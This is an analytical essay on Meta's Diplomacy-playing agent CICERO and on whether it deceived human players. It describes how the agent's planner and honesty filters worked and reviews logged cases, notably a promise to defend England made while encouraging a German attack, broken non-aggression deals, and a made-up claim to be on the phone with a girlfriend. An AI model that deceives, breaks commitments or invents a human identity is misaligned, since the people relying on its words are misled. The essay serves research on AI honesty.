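# Meta's CICERO Diplomacy agent and the dispute over whether it deceived human players

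## What was CICERO, and what did Meta claim about its honesty?

CICERO is an AI agent that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and break them. Meta announced it on November 22, 2022, in a post titled *CICERO*, which called it the first AI to reach human-level performance in the game. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues published the technical account, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, in the journal Science that December. They wrote that CICERO had been largely honest with the people it talked to, but other researchers who examined its game records disagreed.

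### The game

Diplomacy takes place on a map of Europe, starting in 1901. The players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Of the map's 75 regions, 34 are supply centers, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright. Every winter, players with more centers than armies and fleets may build new units, and players with fewer must disband some.

In spring and fall, the players first talk privately in pairs about anything they like. Each then secretly writes one order for every unit they have, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. A unit attacking another alone usually fails, because equal strength ends in a standoff. The attacker needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. A player without allies makes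 little progress, so much of the conversation is about asking for support for a move into one region and offering it for a move into another.

Agreements between players are not binding. Players call attacking an ally or breaking a deal a "stab". It is tempting because an ally who trusts you leaves the shared border thinly guarded and learns of the attack only when the orders take effect.

The scoring adds to the temptation. An outright winner takes 100% of the points, but most games end without one. CICERO's games stopped at the end of 1908, and sum-of-squares scoring then gave a player with *c* centers a share equal to *c*² divided by the sum of all seven players' squares. If the final counts are 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0, the squares add up to 238, so the leader gets 100/238, or 42%, and the second-place player gets 27%. If the leader takes one center from that player on the last turn, their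 counts become 11 and 7, and their scores become 50% and 20%.

Players hesitate to betray, or "stab", an ally because the game goes on after most stabs and the victim remembers. The Meta team, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, wrote that the best players lie very infrequently because lying destroys the trust they have built. People are also not very good at hiding a stab. According to *On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay by someone with experience of online play, players should expect an attack when a talkative partner suddenly turns curt.

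### Why self-play was not enough

Chess and Go programs became unbeatable largely through self-play, in which copies of an agent play one another and learn from the results. This works for two players with strictly opposed interests because, with enough computing power, certain self-play algorithms provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, whatever their habits.

That guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. Several ways of cooperating may each work well among players who share them and fail with everyone else, like driving on the left or on the right. Copies of one agent will settle on some set of conventions, but nothing in self-play steers them toward the ones humans use. Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Their self-play algorithm was superhuman in the two-player game but did poorly against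 several people, because it had learned a style of play that potential human allies didn't expect. Language adds to the problem, since earlier agents that learned to negotiate by self-play drifted into messages that no person could read. Self-play did succeed in multiplayer poker, an apparent exception, and Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that this may be because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

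CICERO had to learn from people as well as from playing against itself. Its dialogue model, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained to imitate human players, writes the messages. Its strategic reasoning module predicts what the other players will do and picks CICERO's orders. The module also passes the dialogue model a set of planned orders, called the "intent", on which to base each message.

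### The 2022 trial

Meta tested CICERO in an online league on webDiplomacy.net. The games were "blitz" Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn so that a whole game fit into two hours. Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, CICERO played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game.

CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. The second figure follows from the first, since the scores in each game add up to 100% and six human players shared what CICERO left. CICERO's score was also about 1.8 times an equal seventh of the points (14.3%), which is perhaps a more informative comparison.

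CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played five or more. The only player in that smaller group who ranked higher had an average score of 35% over 11 games. CICERO came tenth in the full list of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only once, and one good game is weak evidence of skill. CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament had 21 participants and counted each player's best three results.

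CICERO played at the level of a strong human, but it did not dominate people as computers do in chess. Bakhtin and colleagues note that longer negotiation periods, where players go into more detail, could be a harder test. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) added two dozen games, in which CICERO again outplayed people.

### The honesty claim

The disputed sentence is in the discussion section of the Science paper. Meta's researchers wrote that, although dishonesty is commonplace in Diplomacy, they had reached human-level play by using the strategic reasoning module to make CICERO's messages "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners."

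This is a claim about what Meta achieved. The sentence explains how CICERO reached its level of play, and the explanation only works if the dialogue really was largely honest. If the sentence had only stated a design goal, CICERO could have missed that goal without anyone having misdescribed the system.

Bakhtin and colleagues do not quantify "largely" with a count of how many of the 5,277 league messages matched what CICERO was planning. The closest measure is a test on 126 positions from human games, in which two expert players judged about 93% of the dialogue model's messages consistent with the agent's plan. I would not assume that figure holds for the league games.

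The raters were co-authors who had picked the positions because they found them interesting, and the messages had not yet gone through the filters CICERO used in games.

The paper qualifies its honesty claim in the next paragraph, which says that CICERO "occasionally sent messages that contained grounding errors, contradicted its plans," or were otherwise strategically poor. A grounding error is a message that doesn't fit the state of the game or the earlier conversation. The authors treat all of these as mistakes that their filters missed, and they suspect that the mistakes raised little suspicion because players were short of time and people make similar ones. In the example Meta chose to publish, from a test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and then objected to the move, and Italy protested that it had been Austria's idea. That looks like confusion, and nobody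 gained by it. A message that contradicts the sender's plans is more awkward for the honesty claim, because the recipient ends up with a false belief about what the sender will do, whether or not any part of the system was directed at producing one.

The claim became stronger outside the journal. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's creators, as saying that the agent is "designed to never intentionally backstab". The post also reports that Meta's promotional video implied CICERO was "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative". Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion and a co-author of the paper, told a reporter that CICERO "performs better when it doesn't lie". The resulting Vice article, *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, went further and described the agent as totally honest. An AI researcher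 who was not involved in the project read the paper closely and wrote in The Conversation that CICERO "always plays straight".

Goff was more careful, saying that CICERO had learned not to volunteer information without a purpose but would "usually" answer a specific question honestly. By that standard, CICERO could keep quiet about an attack and still count as honest.

It also allows for broken promises. The team explained on Reddit that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, because it "may change its mind", but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead an opponent. The team was therefore claiming that CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them. If CICERO promises France support, plans to give it, and drops the plan two minutes later, it has broken its promise without contradicting that claim. To refute the claim, a critic would need to show that CICERO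 made a promise it did not plan to keep at the time.

### What the players did not know

The people in the league did not know that one of their opponents was a machine. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents, but nobody told the players that CICERO was in their games, and they could not see one another's usernames.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that CICERO was a bot. They wanted to test blind how well it could pass as a human, and they expected that disclosure would prevent a fair measurement of its play. Some evidence supports the second reason. In their earlier experiments without conversation, a number of players said they had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it. Because players depend on allies, a known bot might do badly for reasons unrelated to its skill, or unusually well if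 people were curious to work with it. The researcher in The Conversation raised a further problem: an opponent who knew that CICERO would never betray them could easily take advantage of it.

The first reason is harder to separate from the concealment, which in that case was part of what the team was testing. The team also considered passing as human in the design, listing the chance that an unnatural rhythm might reveal that the agent was an AI among the risks of sending too many messages. No message during the 40 games indicated that a player believed they were facing an AI, but one person voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game.

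After the experiments, the team informed all participants, asked for consent from those willing to have their conversations with CICERO published, and offered them ways to contact the authors. This consent covered publication, not participation in the games, which had already been played.

The researchers made this decision, and it would have misled the players even if every message CICERO sent had been true, so it isn't evidence about whether the agent's own messages were honest. A message in which CICERO passed itself off as a person would be, because the system itself would have produced it.

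In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) concluded from the game transcripts that CICERO "engages in premeditated deception, breaks the deals to which it had agreed" and tells outright lies. By premeditated deception they mean making a commitment that CICERO never intended to keep, which Meta's team had said it did not do.

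## How did CICERO decide what to tell other players?

Whether CICERO ever made a promise it did not plan to keep depends on what it was planning when it wrote the message. Anyone reading a game afterward has to guess what a human player was planning, but CICERO's plan, called the intent, was an explicit list of orders. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), the technical appendix to the Science paper, describes the procedure in enough detail to follow one message from start to finish.

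### From plan to message

In one position from the Science paper, CICERO is playing France and is stuck in a fight with England, though both would gain by disengaging. CICERO has just asked England whether to call off the fight, and England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic.

CICERO predicts what every player will do, starting from an imitation policy that estimates how likely a person would be to submit each possible set of orders, given the position and the conversation so far. On its own, this policy's predictions are easily skewed by false messages. In one test position, it gave a 94% chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then wrote "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the policy switched to an 85% chance of a convoy to Belgium. People rarely send such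 thanks in human games without a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one.

The planner corrects for this by assuming that players also look after their own interests. It uses an algorithm called piKL, in which the predicted probability of an action *a* is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ). Here τ is the imitation policy, *Q* is the player's expected score from the action, and a larger λ keeps the prediction closer to the imitation policy. If one action's expected score is λ higher than another's, the odds of the player choosing it over the other are *e* (about 2.7) times what imitation alone would predict. CICERO uses a range of λ values for each opponent, because some people stick closely to what they have discussed and others don't. It also runs the prediction separately for each opponent, because players can't react to private conversations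 they haven't seen.

In the example, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. It then picks one set of orders for itself, which sends its fleet back as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. The planner uses only one set so that CICERO's messages match its moves. Preparing a second, false plan to show to an enemy would be the simplest way to make an agent lie, and CICERO does not do this.

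The intent also includes orders for the partner, which are closer to a request than a forecast. CICERO looks for orders that the partner might plausibly submit and that a person might bring up at this point in the conversation. From these, it picks the orders that would help it most if it carried out its own plan.

The dialogue model then writes candidate messages from the intent, the conversation and the position. These go through filters, including 16 classifiers that look for nonsense. In the league games, the classifiers rejected 53% of the messages they checked.

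CICERO recomputes its plan after each message it sends or receives, although in the fast league games it sometimes reused the old plan if no new message had come in. When the turn ends, it submits the last plan it computed. Bakhtin and colleagues show that if England had instead replied that it couldn't trust France, CICERO would have put the chance of an English attack at about 90% and sent its own fleet against Edinburgh. CICERO could therefore offer peace while planning peace, then change its plan and attack in the same turn.

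### Teaching the dialogue model to follow a plan

To learn to write messages that fit a plan, the dialogue model needed examples of messages paired with plans. Meta had 12.9 million messages from human games and the orders that players submitted, but it had no record of what players were planning as they wrote. The orders were a poor substitute because a player may have been lying in a message or may have changed plans later in the turn.

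The team therefore trained another model to label each message with a likely plan. This model predicted the players' orders from the conversation up to the message, followed by two invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered "those orders". The team removed the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive from its training data, because the model would otherwise have learned that players' orders often differ from what they say.

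They found those turns with a "lie score". An early dialogue model estimated how likely each player was to start the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", given the conversation and what the players then did. The score for a turn was the highest combined probability of such complaints from any one player to another. This method didn't require anyone to label lies, but it measured expected accusations, so it could miss a lie that the victim never noticed or remove a turn in which an honest change of plan made someone angry.

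In a small test of the method, the team labeled 194 messages by hand with the orders they described, and the model's predictions contained those orders 97% of the time. The figure was 93% before the team removed the suspicious turns and 77% for the simplest version of the model.

Meta trained CICERO's dialogue model, which wrote its messages, on unfiltered messages from human games, including lies. Andrew Goff, the Diplomacy champion on the team, told Vice that the language model had to "overcome the density of human lying in the training data". Only the labeling model, which took no part in CICERO's games, was trained on a "truthful" subset of human games. Summaries of CICERO often wrongly state that Meta trained CICERO itself on that subset.

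The labels helped with this by changing which plan appeared next to a lie. If a human player planned to attack Belgium but told France, "I won't touch Belgium," the labeling model would usually infer a plan that left Belgium alone, because the message suggested one. The lie would stay in the data, but next to orders that made it true, so the dialogue model would learn to write that sentence when the plan did leave Belgium alone.

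This repair was probably incomplete. The model labeled the sender's plan using all of the sender's conversations, including those with other players. If the liar had told Germany about the attack on Belgium, the model might have labeled the attack as the plan. The dialogue model's training data would then have paired a reassuring message with a hostile plan, which is an example of how to lie. How often this happened is unknown.

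The dialogue model had difficulty with hostile plans. People rarely announce an attack to its victim, so the training data contained few frank messages about attacks for the model to imitate. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that a hostile plan could put the model in a situation unlike those it had learned from.

### What it cost CICERO to break a promise

CICERO chose its own orders by finding the action *a* with the highest value of

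*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*)

Here *u*(*a*) is CICERO's expected final score if it plays *a* against the moves it predicts from the others. τ(*a*) is the probability that the imitation policy gives to *a* after the conversation, and λ is 0.003. The value function used to compute *u* predicts each player's share of the final score, so the average value of *u* is 0.143.

In a hypothetical case, CICERO has promised to support France, and the imitation policy gives the promised move a probability of 0.5 and a betrayal a probability of 0.01. The second term then favors the promised move by 0.003 × ln(0.5/0.01), or about 0.012. CICERO will betray France if doing so raises its expected score by more than 0.012, which is about 8% of an average player's score.

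That is enough to decide between moves of similar value, which is the effect Brown and colleagues describe, but it is small compared with what a stab can earn. In the earlier scoring example, taking one center on the last turn raised the leader's share from 0.420 to 0.496, a gain of 0.076. The penalty would outweigh a guaranteed gain of that size only if the imitation policy gave the stab a probability around 100 billion times lower than that of the promised move.

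The conversation could also rule out a betrayal before the final comparison. CICERO considered about 60 candidate actions for each player and kept the 35 that the imitation policy rated most likely, so a betrayal could be dropped if the policy rated it too unlikely given the conversation.

Neither mechanism binds CICERO to its promises. They make it act as people do after similar conversations, and people in Diplomacy sometimes lie. If human players often attacked in a certain position regardless of what they had said, the imitation policy might give the attack and the promised move the same probability, and the penalty would be zero.

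The expected score did not account for the trust CICERO would lose by breaking a promise to an ally. The value function used the board and recent orders but no messages, so it gave the position after an attack the same value whether or not CICERO had promised not to attack. Bakhtin and colleagues write that CICERO did not model how its dialogue might affect its relationships over the rest of the game. Meta gave CICERO more credit when it announced the agent, saying it could work out that it would need a certain player later and plan to win that player's favor. The planner could value a position in which future cooperation was likely, but it did not consider how a particular message would affect a relationship three game years later.

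The penalty may also have varied during a game. Brown and colleagues adjusted their λ values for the uncertainty of the position and multiplied them by ten on the first turn, to make the openings more varied and humanlike. It is unclear whether the 0.003 was one of these values. If it was, the penalty in the example would have been about 0.12 on the first turn, close to an average player's whole score.

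### The contradiction filter and the value-based filter

Two filters matter most for honesty. One of them, the contradiction filter, checked each message against CICERO's plan. It estimated how likely CICERO's planned orders were, given the conversation, first without the new message and then with it. If the message made those orders noticeably less likely, the filter rejected it. For example, if CICERO planned to enter Belgium, the filter should reject "I'll stay out of Belgium."

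The team tuned the filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO played against people. Annotators had found that 20 of these messages contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of them (65%) and also rejected 24% of the other messages. With so few cases, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 85%. If the league games resembled this sample, a little under 1% of the 5,277 messages CICERO sent, or around 50, would have contradicted the plan. This is a rough guess, because the final agent differed from the early one.

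The filter may have been weakest where it was most needed, when CICERO planned to attack a player it had been friendly to. Its threshold was a drop of 0.005, apparently in the probability of the planned orders. If CICERO had been friendly to France for several turns, the probability of an attack might already have been below 0.005, so no further reassurance could lower it by enough to trigger the filter.

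There is some evidence that the contradictions were ordinary mistakes. A Diplomacy expert reviewed messages from five games that CICERO played against itself and found no blocked contradiction that would have helped the agent. Five games are too few to prove this, but if the dialogue model had regularly produced useful lies, some should have appeared.

The value-based filter was meant to stop CICERO from revealing too much. Because CICERO based its messages on its real plans, it was prone to disclosing things such as which of a player's territories it was about to attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing that you are going to play rock in rock-paper-scissors.

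1. The dialogue model wrote eight candidate messages.
2. For each one, the planner predicted how the recipient would respond if CICERO sent it.
3. The planner then calculated CICERO's expected score from carrying out its existing plan against that response. The recipient could react to the message but not to the plan itself, which they would not know.
4. If the best and worst candidates differed by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, the filter dropped the bottom three and CICERO chose at random from the rest.

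The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. Diplomacy experts compared messages the filter kept with messages it dropped. When they had a preference, they favored the kept message 62% of the time.

The calculation did not take into account whether a message was true. Suppose CICERO planned to attack France in Belgium. A message announcing the attack would lead France to defend, so it would score badly. A question about Germany might draw French units away and score well. A false promise to leave Belgium alone could score well for the same reason, and the contradiction filter would then have to catch it. The value-based filter removed the worst candidates rather than picking the best one. But it applied when wording made the most difference to CICERO's score, and it then favored messages that left the recipient with beliefs useful to CICERO, whether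 true or false.

### What the design left open

A message that passed every filter and matched CICERO's plan could still mislead its recipient if the plan later changed. CICERO might promise England support, receive a message from Germany ten seconds later, and drop the plan. No rule required it to tell England. The model that decided when to send messages took the conversation and the board as input, but not CICERO's plans, so a change of plan did not by itself prompt a correction. Any later message to England would draw on the new plan but might be about something else.

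*More Victories, Less Cooperation* counts an unannounced change of this kind as deception even if the player did not intend to deceive, because the partner keeps acting on the old belief. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later LessWrong post, argues that a plan which can change after every message is too unstable to support a claim of honesty, and that CICERO's consistency "hardly deserved the name". This is a fair objection to calling CICERO trustworthy, but it isn't evidence of premeditated deception, and human players also change their minds during a five-minute turn.

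The league setup could more directly cause a message to contradict CICERO's plan. To respond quickly, Meta used a separate machine for each conversation and another to update the orders. The machine writing to England would start again if England sent a message, but not if Germany did. Writing a message took 10 to 30 seconds, and in that time the machine handling the orders could have switched to a new plan with Germany. England would then receive a promise that CICERO's latest orders already contradicted. Brown and colleagues say only that messages could be slightly out of date with respect to other conversations, and they do not describe such a case. It would be an exception to the team's claim that messages matched the plan when CICERO sent them, though one caused by a delay rather than an intent to deceive.

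CICERO's promises about later turns were less closely tied to its planning, because the planner chose orders only for the current turn. A model filled in the rest of the intent, up to the next turn of moves, by predicting which orders a person would probably be discussing. If CICERO offered to support Italy next spring, the offer reflected how people tend to talk in that position. When spring came, the planner chose orders afresh. The intent did not extend far enough to cover a promise of an alliance until the end of the game.

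An intent also cannot be conditional. Players naturally tell allies things like "I'll support you if anyone attacks", but orders take effect simultaneously, so CICERO couldn't wait to see whether an attack came. Its plan either included the support order or did not. The dialogue model could still write conditional promises, because human players often make them.

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave CICERO little control over its explanations, its questions or the information it revealed. It could truthfully announce a move but invent the reason for it. One of the nonsense classifiers targeted bad explanations, but it had learned to distinguish human writing from poor machine writing, so a false reason that sounded human could pass.

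Remarks about feelings or life outside the game had no connection to a plan either. The dialogue model had learned from people who mentioned their time zones, internet connections and previous games. The team blocked roughly 100 words and phrases to stop it from doing the same, but no list could cover everything a person might mention. Some of CICERO's friendliness was deliberate. To improve its opening messages, the team gave the dialogue model samples written by expert players, including one to Germany that read, "I always like to see Germany doing well as Austria."

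Finally, CICERO could stay silent about a hostile plan. The team added rules to make it start more conversations. After the first two years of a game, these rules applied when CICERO planned to support the other player, convoy their army or attack a common enemy. No equivalent rule applied when it planned to attack that player. In an example from the Science paper, England plans to convoy an army to Norway and enter the Barents Sea, which threatens Russia. The dialogue model's message to Germany mentions both moves. Its message to Russia asks whether Russia would mind an army in Norway but leaves out the Barents Sea.

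## Do the game logs show CICERO deceiving people?

Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, and his colleagues examined the game records that Meta had released, and their paper describes four cases in which they conclude that CICERO deceived people. They posted the paper in August 2023, and the journal Patterns published it in May 2024. Park told Courthouse News that Meta's description of CICERO as "largely honest and helpful" had struck him as "suspiciously rosy and overconfident". He doubted that an honest agent could have finished in the top 10%, because betraying an ally at the right moment is an advantage in Diplomacy.

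### What Park and colleagues mean by deception

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating human text. Lying, in the ordinary sense, means saying something you believe to be false, and it is hard to say whether CICERO believes anything. Park and colleagues' definition avoids that question. They consider instead whether we would call the same pattern of behavior deceptive in a person.

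This definition covers more than lying, since a player who tells England only true things can still deceive it by not mentioning a planned attack. It also requires a regular pattern, so one false statement is not enough.

A reader commenting on *On the Diplomacy AI* compared CICERO to a computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization that sometimes attacks despite a peace treaty, and argued that such behavior is too far from real life to count as deception. The comparison leaves out CICERO's conversations with its human opponents, who read what it wrote about its plans and could move their units accordingly. If they formed false beliefs as a result, it doesn't matter for the definition of deception that the stakes were only a game.

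For promises, Park and colleagues use a stricter test. An honest player must mean a commitment when making it and must then keep it.

Mike Lewis said that Meta had designed CICERO never to backstab intentionally, that its messages matched the actions it planned at the time, and that its plans sometimes changed. Park and colleagues quote only the words "never intentionally backstab", which they explain as a promise not to attack allies. An attack on an ally would break that promise, but it would be consistent with Lewis's full statement if CICERO's plans had changed after it sent its messages.

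The accusations also require more than the definition does, because "premeditated deception" refers to what CICERO intended and "lie" normally implies that the speaker knows the statement is false. A promise about the current turn can be tested by checking whether the promised order was in CICERO's intent when it wrote the message.

### The promise to defend England

The most serious case comes from game 438141, in which CICERO played France and people played England and Germany. According to Park and colleagues, CICERO first decided with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England there if anyone invaded. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack and also said, "England thinks I'm supporting him."

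The promise could have made a difference. Germany would need three units to dislodge an English fleet with French support, but only two without it. England might also have sent other units elsewhere because it was counting on France.

Park and colleagues argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, because it made its promise to England after it had planned the attack with Germany. If a person did this, most of us would agree, because we would assume they still had the attack in mind while reassuring England.

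That assumption needs checking for CICERO, because it recomputed its plan as it sent and received messages. Its opening message to Germany is also weaker evidence of a decision than Park and colleagues suggest. CICERO asked Germany which of them should advance on the North Sea. The question assumes that one of them would, which suggests an attack, but it doesn't show that CICERO had settled on a plan. CICERO's intents also had little control over the questions it asked.

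Later retellings described a more definite plot. In The Conversation's *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, members of the team wrote that CICERO had approached Germany with a plan to trick England into leaving itself open to invasion. CICERO's question about who should move was not a plan to trick anyone, although its later remark about England makes it easy to read such a plan into the question.

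At least three explanations fit the messages:

- **CICERO planned the attack throughout.** In this case, the promise contradicted its intent and got past the filter that was supposed to catch such contradictions. This would be premeditated deception as Park and colleagues define it, and Lewis's statement would be wrong for this message.
- **CICERO changed its plan twice.** It might have leaned toward attacking, switched to supporting England while they were talking, and switched back when it returned to Germany. This sounds contrived, but each conversation changed what CICERO expected the other players to do, so its plan could swing as it went from one to the other.
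- **CICERO had two plans at once.** In the league games, Brown and colleagues ran each conversation on its own machine, and the planner relied on random sampling. The machine writing to England could therefore have planned to support it while the machine writing to Germany planned an attack.

Brown and colleagues don't report the third possibility happening, but the setup they describe allows it. If it happened, what CICERO "really" intended would be hard to determine, since each message could have matched the plan on the machine that wrote it.

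Park and colleagues searched records covering thousands of messages and picked this exchange because it looked so bad. A search like that will turn up rare accidents, so the second and third explanations can't be dismissed as unlikely coincidences. It will also turn up cases that fit the first explanation, since the contradiction filter missed about a third of the contradictions in Meta's test. The messages don't show which of the three is right.

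The remark that England thought it had French support is the most incriminating part, but it has a partly innocent explanation. When the dialogue model wrote to Germany, its input included CICERO's conversations with all the other players, including the promise to England. It was also trained on human games, in which players presumably boast to one ally about fooling another. The remark therefore doesn't prove that CICERO made the promise in order to fool England, but it does show that by then CICERO was using England's false belief to encourage a German attack. Park and colleagues don't report any message from CICERO correcting that belief.

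A critic on LessWrong, who had also objected to how easily CICERO's plans changed, reviewed the exchange and accepted that repeated replanning was technically possible, but thought this was no defense. In the critic's view, CICERO has deceived another player if its words and moves look like a deceptive strategy and that player suffers for it, whatever its plan was at each moment. Meta's rule was too loose to prevent this.

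That is a good argument against calling CICERO honest in any ordinary sense. But it doesn't show that CICERO never intended to keep its promise, because that claim is about its plan at a particular moment.

Park and colleagues also don't say what CICERO ordered that turn. The order matters because CICERO had given England and Germany incompatible impressions. If it ordered its unit to support England's fleet, it kept its promise to England and misled Germany. If it supported the German attack or used the unit in some other way, it broke its promise. Even then, the order would show only CICERO's final plan, which may not have been its plan when it made the promise.

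In their Alignment Forum summary of the paper, Park, Goldstein and colleagues write that CICERO won this game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and they attribute the win to its repeated deception. The result shows that CICERO played well, but it can't show how much this promise contributed to the win or whether CICERO meant it.

### The broken agreements with England and Russia

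In the same game, CICERO agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area both players keep their units out of. It then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues call this a betrayal and say CICERO systematically betrayed allies who no longer helped it win.

This time the agreement came before the proposal to attack, so the natural explanation is that CICERO changed its plan. Park and colleagues don't claim that it was insincere when it made the agreement. They also don't say whether French units entered the zone after CICERO proposed the attack. If CICERO dropped the idea before the turn ended, it was disloyal in conversation but kept the agreement on the board.

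It is also unclear what would make such an agreement sincere for CICERO. A demilitarized zone often lasts for several turns, longer than the planner looked ahead, so any plan that left the area alone in the current turn was consistent with the agreement. The dialogue model could propose or accept a zone because human players do so in similar positions. Brown and colleagues set it to write like players in roughly the top 20% by rating, so it may have used the term "demilitarized zone" much as strong players do, but without any plan to stay out of the area later.

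The agreement with Russia raises the same problem. CICERO, playing Austria, agreed with the person playing Russia that they would not attack each other, but later attacked. When Russia asked why, CICERO replied that, to be honest, "I thought you would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me."

The attack broke the agreement, so CICERO fails the second half of Park and colleagues' test. Nothing in the exchange shows that CICERO was planning the attack when it made the agreement. But Lewis's assurance that messages matched current plans doesn't help much, because if an agreement covers turns the planner hasn't considered, there is no plan for the message to match or contradict.

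CICERO's explanation is more revealing than the attack. Park and colleagues present it as CICERO explaining its deception, but the words describe a preemptive strike. CICERO predicted what other players would do, so the explanation could be accurate if it had predicted a Russian attack. However, the dialogue model's input included the conversations, the board, past orders and the current plan, but not the predictions that had led to an earlier attack. The model was therefore writing a plausible excuse for someone in Austria's position, which could be true only by luck.

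The explanation was misleading because Russia had asked for CICERO's reason and would naturally have taken the answer to be that reason. Calling it a lie would go too far, since nothing suggests that CICERO had the real reason available and chose to give a false one.

The LessWrong critic thought Park and colleagues were too strict in requiring players to keep every promise. Suppose you agree to share an apartment with someone and are then offered your dream job in another town. You can back out without having been dishonest, especially if you tell them right away. If you say nothing for weeks while they turn down other apartments, you have treated them much worse.

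This standard seems better than either side's. Under it, CICERO may change its plans but may not leave its ally relying on the old ones. That is hard to meet in Diplomacy, where warning someone of an attack usually ruins it. CICERO gave no warning in the cases Park and colleagues describe, so it would fail this standard too, as would any human player who made a surprise attack on an ally.

### "I am on the phone with my gf"

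The fourth case, which involves no promise, began when CICERO's infrastructure went down for ten minutes. When CICERO came back, a human player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped CICERO by leading the player to trust it as a fellow human. The statement was certainly false, and no later change of plan could excuse it. It is easier to show that CICERO said something untrue in this case than in the other three.

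This case also shows the least sign of strategy. The planner dealt with orders on the board and had no information about why CICERO had been away. The dialogue model had learned from messages by people who did take phone calls and have girlfriends. The team blocked a list of words and phrases to try to reduce such inventions.

The list of blocked terms may even have made it harder for CICERO to give a more truthful answer. It included "internet" because the model also tended to invent technical problems. The filter would therefore have rejected a message blaming CICERO's internet connection, even though that explanation would have been closer to what happened.

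The answer still wasn't honest, because the player asked a sincere question and got made-up details about a human life. In a league game, such an answer would also have helped keep Meta's test blind, even if no part of the system had that goal. Such answers could count as deception under Park and colleagues' definition if they were regular, since imitating text is one of the outcomes it covers. The developers' description suggests that invented personal details were a recurring problem before they added the filter, but they don't report how many got through afterward.

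### What the records can and cannot show

Park and colleagues say they found "numerous examples" of deception that the Science paper had not reported. They describe four, but we can't work out from these how often CICERO deceived people. To find that out, someone would have to count all the promises CICERO made, including the ones it kept, and compare them with its orders.

Park and colleagues also didn't find all of the cases by reading the logs themselves. They credit the exchange with Russia to a 2022 source by Belfield, and the girlfriend message to a 2022 source by Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's developers. The Science paper left out the girlfriend message, but it was public before Park and colleagues wrote about it.

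"Largely honest" allows for some exceptions. If the rough estimate from Meta's filter test is right, about 99% of the league messages were consistent with CICERO's plan, but a determined reader could still find several alarming examples. Only four cases have been published, but there may be more. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* compared CICERO with human players more systematically and found it less deceptive and less persuasive.

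The public records of CICERO's games are incomplete. Meta's code repository, *diplomacy cicero*, includes game data and visualizations, but only the conversations with players who agreed to their release. A count of deceptions based on these conversations could be skewed if players whom CICERO had betrayed were more or less willing to agree. Individual cases could also be misread. If CICERO changed its plan because of a message from Italy, but Italy's player had not agreed to release it, a reader would see the change without its cause and might mistake it for planned deception.

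The best evidence about the North Sea promise would be CICERO's intent when it wrote to England. Park and colleagues don't report that intent and rely on the messages. Meta released the model files, so someone could rerun the planner from that point in the game. Because of the random sampling, a single run might not reproduce the original plan, but many runs would show how often CICERO planned to support England. The case for premeditated deception would be much stronger if it almost never did, while Lewis's explanation would be plausible even for this exchange if it often did. The test would work best if the released data includes all of France's conversations from that game, since the planner used them to predict what each player would do.

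## Had CICERO learned to deceive, and did deception help it win?

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* to measure how often CICERO misled people. Each game had two to four human players, with copies of CICERO in the other seats. Unlike the players in Meta's league, these people knew they were playing against bots. People and bots sent 27,665 messages.

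CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. On average, CICERO also finished with more supply centers than people did as each of the seven countries. It averaged 7.9 to their 1.0 as Austria, and the closest result was 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

### How often CICERO broke its promises

The researchers trained a parser to turn each message into a structured record of the moves it described. If a player said they would make a move, or agreed to one that someone else proposed, and then did not order it, the program counted a broken commitment.

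| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments | Messages | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to humans | 53 | 6,960 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 77 | 13,319 | 0.6% |
| Humans to CICERO | 63 | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Humans to humans | 35 | 2,276 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than CICERO, but the rates depend on how much each side talked. CICERO sent about 205 messages per seat and people sent about 107, and many messages promise nothing. Each side broke almost the same number of commitments per seat in a game, 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people. The share of promises each side broke would be the best comparison, but the paper doesn't give the number of promises.

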